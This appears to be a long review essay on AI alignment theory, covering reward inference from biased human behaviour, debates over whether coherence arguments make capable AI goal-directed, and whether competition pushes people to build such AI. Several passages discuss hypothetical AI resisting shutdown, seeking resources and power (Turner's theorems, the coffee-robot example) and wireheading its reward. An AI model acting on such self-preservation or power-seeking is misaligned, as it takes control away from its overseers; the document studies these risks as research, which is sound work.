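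Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning a planner and a reward together without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added some. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then either gave the network 7,000 examples in which it knew the reward, or assumed that the person was close to optimal and started the network off as a near-perfect planner. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an AI earned by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred. These are the averages over the programs, worked out from the published results:

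| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no learning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

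Learning did best overall, mostly because it handled noise better. For the programs that made no random slips, it did no better than assuming perfection, because these programs usually reached the best square whatever their bias, and an AI that knows the best square can go there. Learning helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards earned over 98%, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

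Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately, instead of an exact planner. That holds for the noise-free programs, but the exact planner was far worse for the noisy ones. Their other conclusion, that an AI needs some middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything, is safer.

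The fifth row is the best evidence in the paper for Steinhardt's warning. Without the near-optimal start, the network predicted what all twelve programs would do in new grids more accurately than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were practically worthless. Its predictions for the perfect planner were right 72% of the time, against 62% for the network that had seen known rewards.

### How much error each model tolerates

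Inverse reinforcement learning can use almost any record of human behavior, so it has far more data than methods that need people to label examples. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that we should probably give up on the method unless a small error in the model of people causes a proportionally small error in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Alessandro Abate first asked which errors do no harm at all. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they proved that a model of people as perfectly optimal is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model is robust to some. An AI that uses it will still find the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. Alice fails the second condition on eight days out of nine. If the AI has to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best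 one, the only harmless error is a wrong β. Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed two years earlier that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They proved that, however small the error in the discount rate, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one holds for every reward. The same is true of a small error about how actions lead to outcomes.

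Suppose the commuter can have a pleasure worth 990 today, followed by a discomfort of 1,000 tomorrow, and she counts tomorrow at 99% of today. The two cancel out, so she accepts half the time. An AI that knows both amounts but assumes she counts tomorrow at 98% calculates that the offer is worth 990 − 980 = 10 to her. To explain her indifference, it has to infer a dislike worth 10 that she doesn't have. If the amounts were a hundred times larger, the inferred dislike would be worth 1,000. The error has no limit because gains and losses of any size can nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out such rewards in advance, which helps only if the person's true reward isn't one of them.

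They also proved that a tiny error in the observed behavior can almost reverse the inferred reward. Someone who takes the bridge 50.1% of the time seems to prefer it, and at 49.9% seems to prefer the river road. A person who is nearly indifferent between the two would lose little from this reversal, but near-random choices may also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly, and that person would lose a lot.

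Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct a person whose behavior is almost exactly what the model predicts but whose reward the AI gets badly wrong. But they have to distort the person's choice probabilities at exactly the actions the AI observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then prove that, under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, where c is a constant from that assumption. Roughly, the assumption is that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Natural biases often satisfy this, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it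 fails.

Their bound also covers wrong discount rates. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues cap the size of rewards and assume that the data identify the reward uniquely. But the bound is weak for a patient person. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 200, and a divergence of 5 is already enough for the model to assign less than a 1% chance to something the person always does.

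### Tests on real people

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that assumed they were near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong landing spot. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behavior into the model, the error shrank steadily, with no sudden failures. The test was easy because the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad.

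By 2025 researchers were estimating more specific weaknesses, such as the attentional biases in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). Kim, Jeong and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their model assumes that people look only a few steps ahead and that the number of steps changes with the situation. In situations held back from training, it correctly predicted the person's move 64.7% of the time at the crossing, compared with 54.9% for the standard model, and 71.8% of the time on the highway, compared with 62.9%.

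The inferred rewards changed much less. Rewards from the new model correlated with those from the standard model at about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of the new model correlated at only about 0.80 and 0.87, so replacing the model of people made little more difference than retraining. This may mean the reward is robust to errors about foresight. It may also mean both models share some other error. Comparing the models with each other can't show which is closer to what the participants wanted. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, predicted the moves better than either, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

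Anca Dragan, who worked on both the 2019 experiment and the Lunar Lander study, calls the Boltzmann model "completely wrong" in her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, but says it can still be useful. The experiments are consistent with her view as long as the task is small.

### What Shah thought was left to try

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah accepted that these methods would often miss the true utility function, if there is one, but hoped that some might find a utility function good enough to maximize. Besides assuming or learning a mistake model, researchers could look inside the planner, which for people means studying the brain. They could also build in assumptions about how behavior relates to preferences, such as that regret is bad. Shah was optimistic about comparing what people say with what they do. The two should mostly agree, and an AI could have rules for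 when they don't, but he knew of no work that tried to resolve these conflicts.

Another approach is to accept a slightly wrong utility function but optimize it less. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction of them. If one action in a thousand looks best only because of an error in the function, a maximizer will always take it, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 10% will take it one time in a hundred. Shah thinks keeping several candidate utility functions doesn't give the same protection, because an AI that has used all the evidence will maximize their average, which is itself a single function.

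In the comments, Shah said he thought people infer one another's goals surprisingly well, and he didn't know why. A commenter suggested that we simulate other people using our own brains, which are very similar to theirs, and pointed out that we do worse with people whose brains work unusually. An AI would lack that similarity unless someone built it in.

Another commenter asked whether an AI could treat what it learned as the interim values of people still working out what they want. Shah replied that uncertainty, combined with an expectation of systematic mistakes, might be enough. But he leaned toward the view that "expected explicit utility maximizers are the wrong framework to use."

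## December 2018: whether rational choice theory makes a capable AI goal-directed

Shah ended the first chapter suspecting that explicit utility maximizers were the wrong framework, and in the second he asked why so many people expected a capable AI to be one. The question matters because of what he calls the misspecified goal argument, the familiar worry that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals will work against us. Shah agrees with this argument, provided the AI has goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he tries to explain what it means to have a goal. In the next essay, published on 3 December 2018, he asks whether the mathematics of rational choice shows that a superintelligent AI must have one.

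### What counts as goal-directed

Two programs play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One uses minimax, which searches ahead for the move with the best guaranteed result, and the other looks up every position in a table. Nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the other keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

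Shah bases his working definition on that difference. He calls a system goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. People make this kind of prediction when they warn that a robot sent for coffee will stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

The definition leaves a lot to judgment. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal, but not "follow this exact policy" or "take actions that start with the letter A", and he admits he has no theory that separates them. Looking inside a system doesn't settle whether it is goal-directed. A program that searches for the best-scoring action usually is, but one that scores actions by their first letter is not, and people often pursue goals that aren't explicitly represented in their brains. Shah considers gathering power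 a likely consequence of having a goal, not part of the definition. A commenter asked why "do what this person approves of" shouldn't count as a goal. Shah later said he would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", though he still thought it mattered whether an AI pursues goals that belong to someone else.

He also suspected that we talk about goals mostly when we don't understand something. People once explained the complexity of living things by a designer's purposes, and made much better predictions after they understood natural selection. Similarly, anyone who knows that OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself can guess which tricks it never encountered in training. If pursuing a goal is only our default explanation for clever things, we should be much less sure that it applies to a superintelligence.

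### The theorem and the money pump

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. We can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) sets out the axioms in full.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
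|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X | It has some ranking of apples and bananas, even if that is a tie |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | Apples over bananas and bananas over cherries means apples over cherries |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any p between 0 and 1 | If it prefers apples to bananas, it prefers a coin flip for an apple or a cherry to one for a banana or a cherry |
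| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z beats Y, and Y beats some other mixture | A near-certain apple, with a tiny risk of a cherry, beats a sure banana |

In a comment on his essay, Shah describes the theorem as a way of writing choices down compactly. With ten outcomes, recording the agent's choice from every pair takes 45 entries. If its choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If the options include gambles, the number of possible choices is infinite, but the choices of an agent that obeys the axioms can still be described with ten numbers, which can take any values.

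The claim that violating the axioms loses money comes from a separate argument, the money pump, which is supposed to show why an agent should obey them. Take an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays to swap the apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and three cents less. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy (keeping the apple) is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

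Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from cases like this that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. If we could spot a way to money-pump a superintelligence, the superintelligence could spot it too and would stop behaving in the way that made it possible. Many readers went further and concluded that the AI will be dangerous, because it will look like an expected utility maximizer and expected utility maximizers are dangerous.

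### A utility function for any behavior

Shah's essay, first titled *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* and later changed to "do not entail", is directed at that further step. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, so that for every history h of what it has seen and done we know its next action. Now define a utility function, much like the reward that made anyone look perfectly rational in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper:

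U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

No policy can earn more than 1 at each step, so every policy maximizes the U written for it.

Suppose a random number generator makes a robot's arm twitch up or down each second. In one four-second run, the arm goes up, down, down, up. The utility function U gives a point for each of those movements, so the robot scores 4. With the same numbers, a robot that held its arm up throughout would score 2. The twitching robot therefore maximizes U perfectly, and no sequence of trades would show it wasting anything it values.

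The robot never uses U to choose its actions. Someone has to watch the robot or read its program, and then write U to fit. One commenter recalled having called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. This fits Shah's argument that calling something an expected utility maximizer based on its behavior alone rules out no behavior.

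A co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction pointed out that it needs one repair. Suppose the robot's fifth twitch would tip it off the table and end the run with 5 points. If it steadied itself instead, it would lose that second's point but could then go back to twitching as instructed and collect a point every second. Saving itself would score higher under U, but the robot doesn't do that. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah had assumed that runs never end, in which case either version works.

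The result is different if utility may depend only on states of the world. If each second with the robot's arm up is worth 1 and each second with it down is worth 0, holding the arm up for four seconds earns 4 and twitching earns 2. If down is worth more than up, holding the arm down beats twitching. Twitching maximizes utility only if the two positions are worth exactly the same, in which case every other behavior does too. Similarly, the fruit trader's three trades could be explained by a wish to make them when utility depended on histories, but judged by the final state, the trader has the same apple and less money.

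*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) gives a good example of what we would miss if we only allowed preferences over states. A traveler pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. They end where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris. Scoring each moment separately would account for that trip, but not for the preferences of a traveler who never wants to visit the same city twice, since whether a city is new depends on the rest of the history.

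Shah's own reason is that utility functions over world states can't capture everything we care about, and that nobody has shown an AI's utility function must be of that kind. A commenter replied that coherence arguments were always meant to apply to utility functions over world states. Shah answered that he would first want to know why we should expect the AI to have preferences over states. He thought there were reasons to expect this, but that anyone who has such a reason already has most of the argument for goal-directed behavior, so the theorem adds little.

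Shah later found most of his technical point in a paper by the philosopher James Dreier, where the problem is called fine individuation. A banana someone turns down on Monday can count as a different option from a banana they accept on Tuesday, so no series of choices can show that their preferences are circular. Dreier proposes asking people what they thought they were choosing between, but this works only if their answers can be trusted, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI.

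### Subgoals, Goodhart's law and wireheading

Shah sees no reason why a twitching robot couldn't be intelligent. It might contain an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, while its arm moves without regard to any of this. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But that is because of people and their incentives, including the economic pressure toward goal-directed AI that he takes up in January, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent choice.

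He then goes through the usual arguments for fearing expected utility maximizers and finds that each relies on a stronger assumption. The argument for convergent instrumental subgoals comes from Stephen Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives", which begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro derives a utility function from those goals, along with a drive to protect it from change, but having some utility function does not imply having goals.

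Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Applied to AI, it suggests that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function ends in catastrophe. Shah points out that this depends on what the function gets wrong. A utility function could assign 1 to some complete histories and 0 to the rest. If its only error is assigning 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, the worst result of maximizing it is that he stubs his toe. The catastrophes come from functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, and those are the functions that lead to goal-directed behavior.

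Wireheading is the danger that an AI will take control of its own reward signal. Shah attributes this to explicit reward maximization, in which the AI tries to maximize the total reward it will ever receive, however it gets it. Such an AI judges a change to its reward system by the reward it would get after the change. Daniel Dewey had argued that the problem disappears if the AI judges the change by its current standards instead. Shah thought AI systems needn't be built as reward maximizers, but he said he didn't know how to build ones that reliably avoid the problem.

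Shah still expects the AI from the first chapter, which maximizes a utility function written out inside it, to be goal-directed most of the time. He reasons that a function someone can write out must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals.

### Whether anyone had made the mistake

About a year later, LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2018, and both reviewers who examined the essay closely accepted the proof. Daniel Filan, who worked at the same Berkeley center as Shah, valued the essay for limiting the valid arguments for worrying about goal-directed AI. He was less happy with the title, because he counted as a coherence argument the idea that you can't be made to give away unlimited money for nothing, which does suggest some goal-directedness. Shah replied that this idea isn't a theorem, since he might give Filan all his money because he valued Filan's happiness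 or expected Filan to spend it better.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim Shah was refuting. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky meant that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model of it. Shah did not dispute that claim. But he had heard people argue directly from the theorem to the conclusion that AI is dangerous, and he thought readers took that argument from Yudkowsky's talks and essays, whether or not Yudkowsky had made it there. Shah said his essay would have been extremely useful to him about a year before he wrote it.

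Kosoy's other objection is that any AI that builds its own detailed model of the world will find that resources and survival are useful, so a generally intelligent AI will have them as subgoals. Shah offered Google Maps as an example of a planner that finds routes without seeking power. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model somebody gave it. That answers the Google Maps example but doesn't quite establish the claim about general intelligence, because a system can represent the fact that money would be useful without acting to get any, just as the intelligent twitching robot does.

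### Goals as the best prediction

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposed calling a system goal-directed if the best way for us to predict it, or the shortest program that predicts it, models it as maximizing expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "it twitches again" over and over predicts it just as well as a much longer one that simulates the world, works out the results of each possible movement, and picks the movement that U favors. Modeling a chess program as a maximizer does help, since asking what would win is far easier than working through the code by hand. Fernandez expected most systems that are goal-directed in this sense to seek computing power and protect their own survival.

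Shah answered that this proves too much. Many of his relatives can best predict a laptop by supposing it wants something, but their laptops won't take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on who is predicting. It is much weaker against the version based on the shortest program, because that program's length doesn't change with the observer's knowledge, except by a constant that depends on the programming language. Another commenter raised a practical problem with both versions. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modeled as a maximizer, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could check whether it deceives us.

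MacDermott and colleagues, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) review in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, later used prediction to measure goal-directedness. They call a decision goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming the agent optimizes that function predicts the decision well. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores highest, and one that wanders at random scores lowest. This improves on treating goal-directedness as a yes-or-no question, and it no longer counts random twitching as pursuing an ordinary goal.

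The measure has trouble with edge cases, as Rajcic and Søgaard show. In a maze without cheese, wandering is as likely to get cheese as anything else, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. A weak system may also fail to reach a goal despite doing its best. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by first testing what a system is capable of, then asking how fully it uses those abilities on a task. Two mice in the same maze are harder to handle, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

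Rajcic and Søgaard's most persistent objection concerns how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a single maze all three goals predict the same path. Xu and Rivera look inside the system instead. They take learning from sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness, and train classifiers to recognize the internal activity of models that learned this way. But the classifier's designers still have to decide what counts as one goal rather than another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that we can measure only how well somebody's model of a system fits it. They may be right, but Shah's definition would still be usable, since he asked only for a goal that predicts behavior in new situations. Moving the mouse to a maze with different food, for example, would rule out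 some of the possible goals.

### A push toward consistency

Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thought the important question was about probability, whereas Shah had answered one about logic. Every behavior fits some utility function, but an agent that is becoming more consistent is more likely to behave in some ways than in others. The agent's internal workings also matter. A creature that twitches because its urges conflict has something to fix, even though an observer could invent a utility function that its twitching maximizes.

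She imagines an assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. If the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. It may have no such reason if it just enjoys saying yes to salespeople. Similarly, two parked cars can look alike from outside when the couple in one are happy where they are and the couple in the other are arguing over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea, but only the second car is likely to leave.

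Grace expects agents that resolve such conflicts to stay much the same but waste less. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. Because wasting less means making more progress toward whatever the agent wanted, becoming more consistent should usually make it more goal-directed in Shah's sense.

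She doesn't claim to know how strong this push is. People have been subject to it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for the push to change an agent from within: the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make a response worthwhile, respond by becoming more consistent, and have the power to alter its own preferences. An agent could instead conclude that losing money is fine, since each trade was an improvement. Its makers might also alter its preferences, but they would be fitting them to their own, and consistency would be a by-product.

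Shah and Grace agreed on most of this. Shah did not object to the step from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but he questioned the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. He doubted that GPT-3, the current language model at the time, cared about anything. The old title had probably encouraged the misunderstanding. Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" with "entail", because in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make likely".

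Richard Ngo, who had written on the subject in 2019, didn't think a better argument about probabilities would help. Grace's argument needs preferences that are separate from behavior, but in a footnote she relies on a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is itself a kind of behavior. Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but maximizing health points would be no guide for a surgeon trying to build an artificial liver. Another commenter replied that a proof that doctors should ration care by something like health points would still be a big advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with rationing, but not with designing livers. His caution seems right for AI design, because the gym example only works once we have been told what the assistant really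 wants.

Other researchers tried to derive the dangerous subgoals directly. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares showed that an agent will take resources if using them gets it strictly more utility. This doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because no amount of resources would improve its score. Alex Turner wanted a result that didn't assume resources were useful, so he considered reward functions drawn at random and an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Suppose a robot can accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. If the robot could choose among 99 states by staying on, staying on would be optimal for 99%.

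Turner's theorems allow for reward functions that favor shutdown or twitching, but show that they are rare. Engineers don't choose reward functions at random, though. Turner granted that this leaves room for argument, but he still thought the results revealed a lot about the pressures that optimization creates. His model also assigns rewards to states of the world, so it assumes that an AI cares about states, which Shah questions.

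### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley, a philosopher, challenged a premise that Shah had not disputed. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and related theorems don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem covers domination and choice, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

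The weak point in the argument is the completeness axiom. A person might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

A gap seems to leave a person open to a money pump. Someone with the egg and a dollar has no preference between that and the album, so they may swap. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may swap again and end up with the egg but without the dollar. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) argues from pumps like this that rationality requires Completeness. Thornley replies that the person doesn't have to make the second swap. They can follow a rule never to choose anything they like less than an option they have already turned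 down. Under this rule, once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album, and they lose nothing they care about by doing so.

The proof that the rule never forces an agent to act against its own preferences assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that it knows which offers are coming and can reason backward from them. Suppose an agent turned down A and must now choose between B, which it likes less than A, and C, which it likes less than B. The rule forbids B, which would leave the agent with C. But both options are worse than A, so an agent that had looked ahead would have taken A to begin with. Few real agents know enough about future offers to do this, and one that doesn't may sometimes have to choose between breaking the rule and taking an option it likes less.

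A critic in the comments proposed proving the missing theorem by swapping the agent's incomparable goods in whichever direction completed a cycle, but Thornley's rule prevents the agent from completing it. Someone else argued that an agent with one small gap in its preferences hardly differs from an expected utility maximizer, so the theorems may still capture something true. Thornley agreed about one gap but pointed out that an agent can have any number of them and behave quite differently. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the supposed theorem more precisely and proved it false in general.

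Thornley's agent decides whether to accept the egg partly by remembering what it turned down. It has no utility function over eggs and albums, but Shah's construction gives it one over complete histories, as it does for any agent. The two objections therefore cover different cases. If utility may depend on the whole history, the theorem is compatible with any behavior, and if utility depends only on outcomes, an agent can avoid being money-pumped without having a utility function.

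### Training that rewards outcomes

Yudkowsky eventually commented on Shah's essay, after the dispute resumed on Twitter. He thought Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that a strategy that goes in circles will earn little reward in almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases reward on later outcomes. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove it. Evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

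A commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes. The second is a reason to think that, if it does, a very capable AI will behave like a consistent maximizer and seek power. Coherence arguments supply only the second. Yudkowsky had based the first on a claim about how developers train AI, and the commenter accepted it because companies were already basing rewards on automatic checks of whether a task had succeeded. The commenter strongly expected powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no proof that they must, and thought safety researchers could make use of the possibility that they might not.

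Another participant objected to this division, saying that "coherence arguments" was the best name available for the whole family, including Yudkowsky's, and that the title had misled many people. The first commenter described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market who don't care about the pretend money, only about getting prices to show their favorite rude numbers. Easy profits would be everywhere, and nobody would take them. The second participant pointed out that those students would soon run out of money and leave the market to whoever traded consistently. That would happen only because the game removes players who lose money. Whether something similar happens to an AI depends on what its training penalizes.

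Yudkowsky is right that training can eliminate many of the strange preferences Shah's construction allows, but training only tests the situations that come up. The tic-tac-toe program with the table would score perfectly under the ordinary rules, and no one could tell from its record that it can't handle new ones. The best reply came in the essay's early comments, from the co-author who had repaired the construction. A table for the real world would be larger than the physical universe, so anything we can build has to be more compact. Being compact isn't enough, since a twitching robot is also very compact, but that robot would fail its training. A system that is small enough to build and succeeds at many varied tasks is much more likely to be working toward results.

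This argument is about machine learning, and if it is right, goal-directed AI is likely but not certain. Shah told Kosoy that when he wrote the series he hadn't expected deep reinforcement learning alone to produce general AI. He had since come to think it had a better chance, which made him think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, though he still didn't think it was clear that this kind of training produces goal-directed AI.

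## January 2019: whether competition leads people to build goal-directed AI

Even if consistency alone doesn't give an AI goals, people may choose to build AI systems that have them. In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, Shah concluded that by default they would, because what we want from AI is easy to state as goals. If people build goal-directed AI only because it is useful, engineers can look for an equally useful design that isn't goal-directed and try to persuade other researchers to adopt it. They wouldn't have this option if every superintelligence had to be goal-directed. The only ways to avoid a slightly wrong goal would then be to get the goal exactly right or to build no superintelligence.

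### The arguments for building it

People want AI to help them achieve their goals. Shah answered that this only requires the person and the AI to pursue the goal together. For example, someone could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only that day's work. He argued that such an AI could be extremely useful without any long-term goal, but he didn't claim it was safe, since very powerful optimization over a single day probably isn't. He conceded that if the AI were much more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to let it make nearly all the decisions.

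Kosoy criticized this weakness about a year later, in the LessWrong review. She doubted that a system could leave a sizable share of the planning to its user and still keep up with a fully autonomous planner. Shah agreed, but suggested that an AI could find plans and leave people to carry them out. Kosoy thought this made little difference. A person who can't understand the plan is just an extension of the AI, she argued, and one who can may as well check it and let the AI carry it out. Checking still matters for safety, but it takes time that a competitor can save by skipping it.

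One January commenter had already argued that competition would push people out of decision-making. The US military wanted human operators to supervise robots and step in if something went wrong, rather than approve each lethal action. Remotely piloted drones need a radio link that an enemy can jam, and air combat was already pushing the limits of human reaction time. In business, Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a glitch in its trading software, yet other firms still trusted algorithms with enormous sums. The commenter expected start-ups to hand control to AI first, because they have less to lose, and established companies to follow.

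Shah was less worried about races. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he said it seemed "somewhat untrue" that competition would make developers continue despite safety failures. A country gains something by threatening its rival with nuclear weapons, but an AI that caused human extinction would also kill the people who built it. He also expected AI to improve gradually, so nobody could say they had won. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a reckless race to superintelligence, but it doesn't address the commenter's examples, where each army or company takes a risk it expects to survive.

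Wei Dai added reasons for building goal-directed AI that have little to do with speed. A group could cooperate by building an AI whose goal they could all verify as a fair combination of their values. People might also trust an AI with explicit values more than one controlled by a distant stranger, and might want an AI with a fixed goal to protect their values from manipulation.

Another argument is that an AI pursuing a goal can find solutions no person would have thought of. Shah's example was move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thought this was a good argument, because goal-directed search was one of the few known ways to exceed human performance. He still wanted to look for alternatives because of the dangers.

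Shah gave less weight to the argument that every intelligent being we know of has goals. If people are the only example, the sample size is one. Octopuses and other clever animals with very different brains might add to the sample, but evolution produced them all through a fairly stupid blind search. Shah took this as a reason to be wary of creating AI by a similar search, but as only weak evidence about other ways of creating it.

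The last argument is that goals make an AI predictable. Someone who watches Magnus Carlsen play an amateur at chess can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Shah said he didn't understand why this was a reason to build such a system if the outcome we can predict is a catastrophe. He added that we usually know much more about a machine we have built than just its goal, and can use that knowledge to predict its behavior better.

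### Does an imitator inherit the goal?

Shah offered imitation learning, in which a system learns to act as a person does, as an example of an agent without goals of its own. Dai doubted this, arguing that a system that predicts what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation apparently has to do the same kind of reasoning, and so becomes goal-directed too. Dai considered a system that can't cope with new situations more like a tool than an agent. Another commenter asked whether we should worry that a neural network imitating Hitler would try to take over the world.

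Shah accepted that an AI that imitates people would be goal-directed to the extent that people are. But if his assistant pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he switches, then its aim was always whatever he wanted at the time rather than X itself, and it would have no reason to protect X from change.

A third participant asked what would cause the switch, since a network trained while Shah was pursuing X and then left alone would probably keep pursuing X. Shah agreed, and said he had in mind a system that keeps learning from the person. He expected such a system to be less prone than the person to seek resources or protect itself, because it would be unsure what the person would do. It might look for more evidence before deciding whether to take a kind of resource it had never seen anyone acquire. He said the imitation learning of the time would instead extrapolate, and might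 take the resource, ignore it or burn it.

Dai was right about a finished copy of a goal-directed person. Shah's reply describes a different machine, whose safety depends on continuing to learn from people and on detecting its own uncertainty. Another commenter added that a more capable person gets better at reaching their own ends, while a more capable imitator should only get better at copying the original, less capable person.

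### Training a chief executive

In theory, a reinforcement learning agent maximizes its total reward for the rest of time, which makes reinforcement learning look like the most direct route to a goal-directed AI. Shah replied that the systems of 2019 didn't behave that way. They repeated what had worked in training and usually failed in unfamiliar situations. They also trained in episodes, such as single games, so he expected them to pursue a goal no further than the end of an episode.

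An episode can be very long, though. To train an AI chief executive by ordinary deep reinforcement learning, engineers would have to let it run a company from beginning to end many times, in different ways, and score the results, which would take far too long. The AI might learn from fragments of the job instead, but then it would have to generalize better than Shah thought likely. He concluded that building such an AI would probably require another method, and that the result might not be goal-directed.

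A commenter asked why researchers didn't train systems to search for the best action. Shah said that, given enough data, systems that learned a model of the world and used it to search for actions did worse than systems that learned directly what to do. He guessed that the learned model was accurate only for familiar actions, so the search found either a familiar action or a nonsensical one that the model scored too highly. He suspected that training in a complex enough environment would produce real search, but he didn't trust his intuition about how complex the environment had to be.

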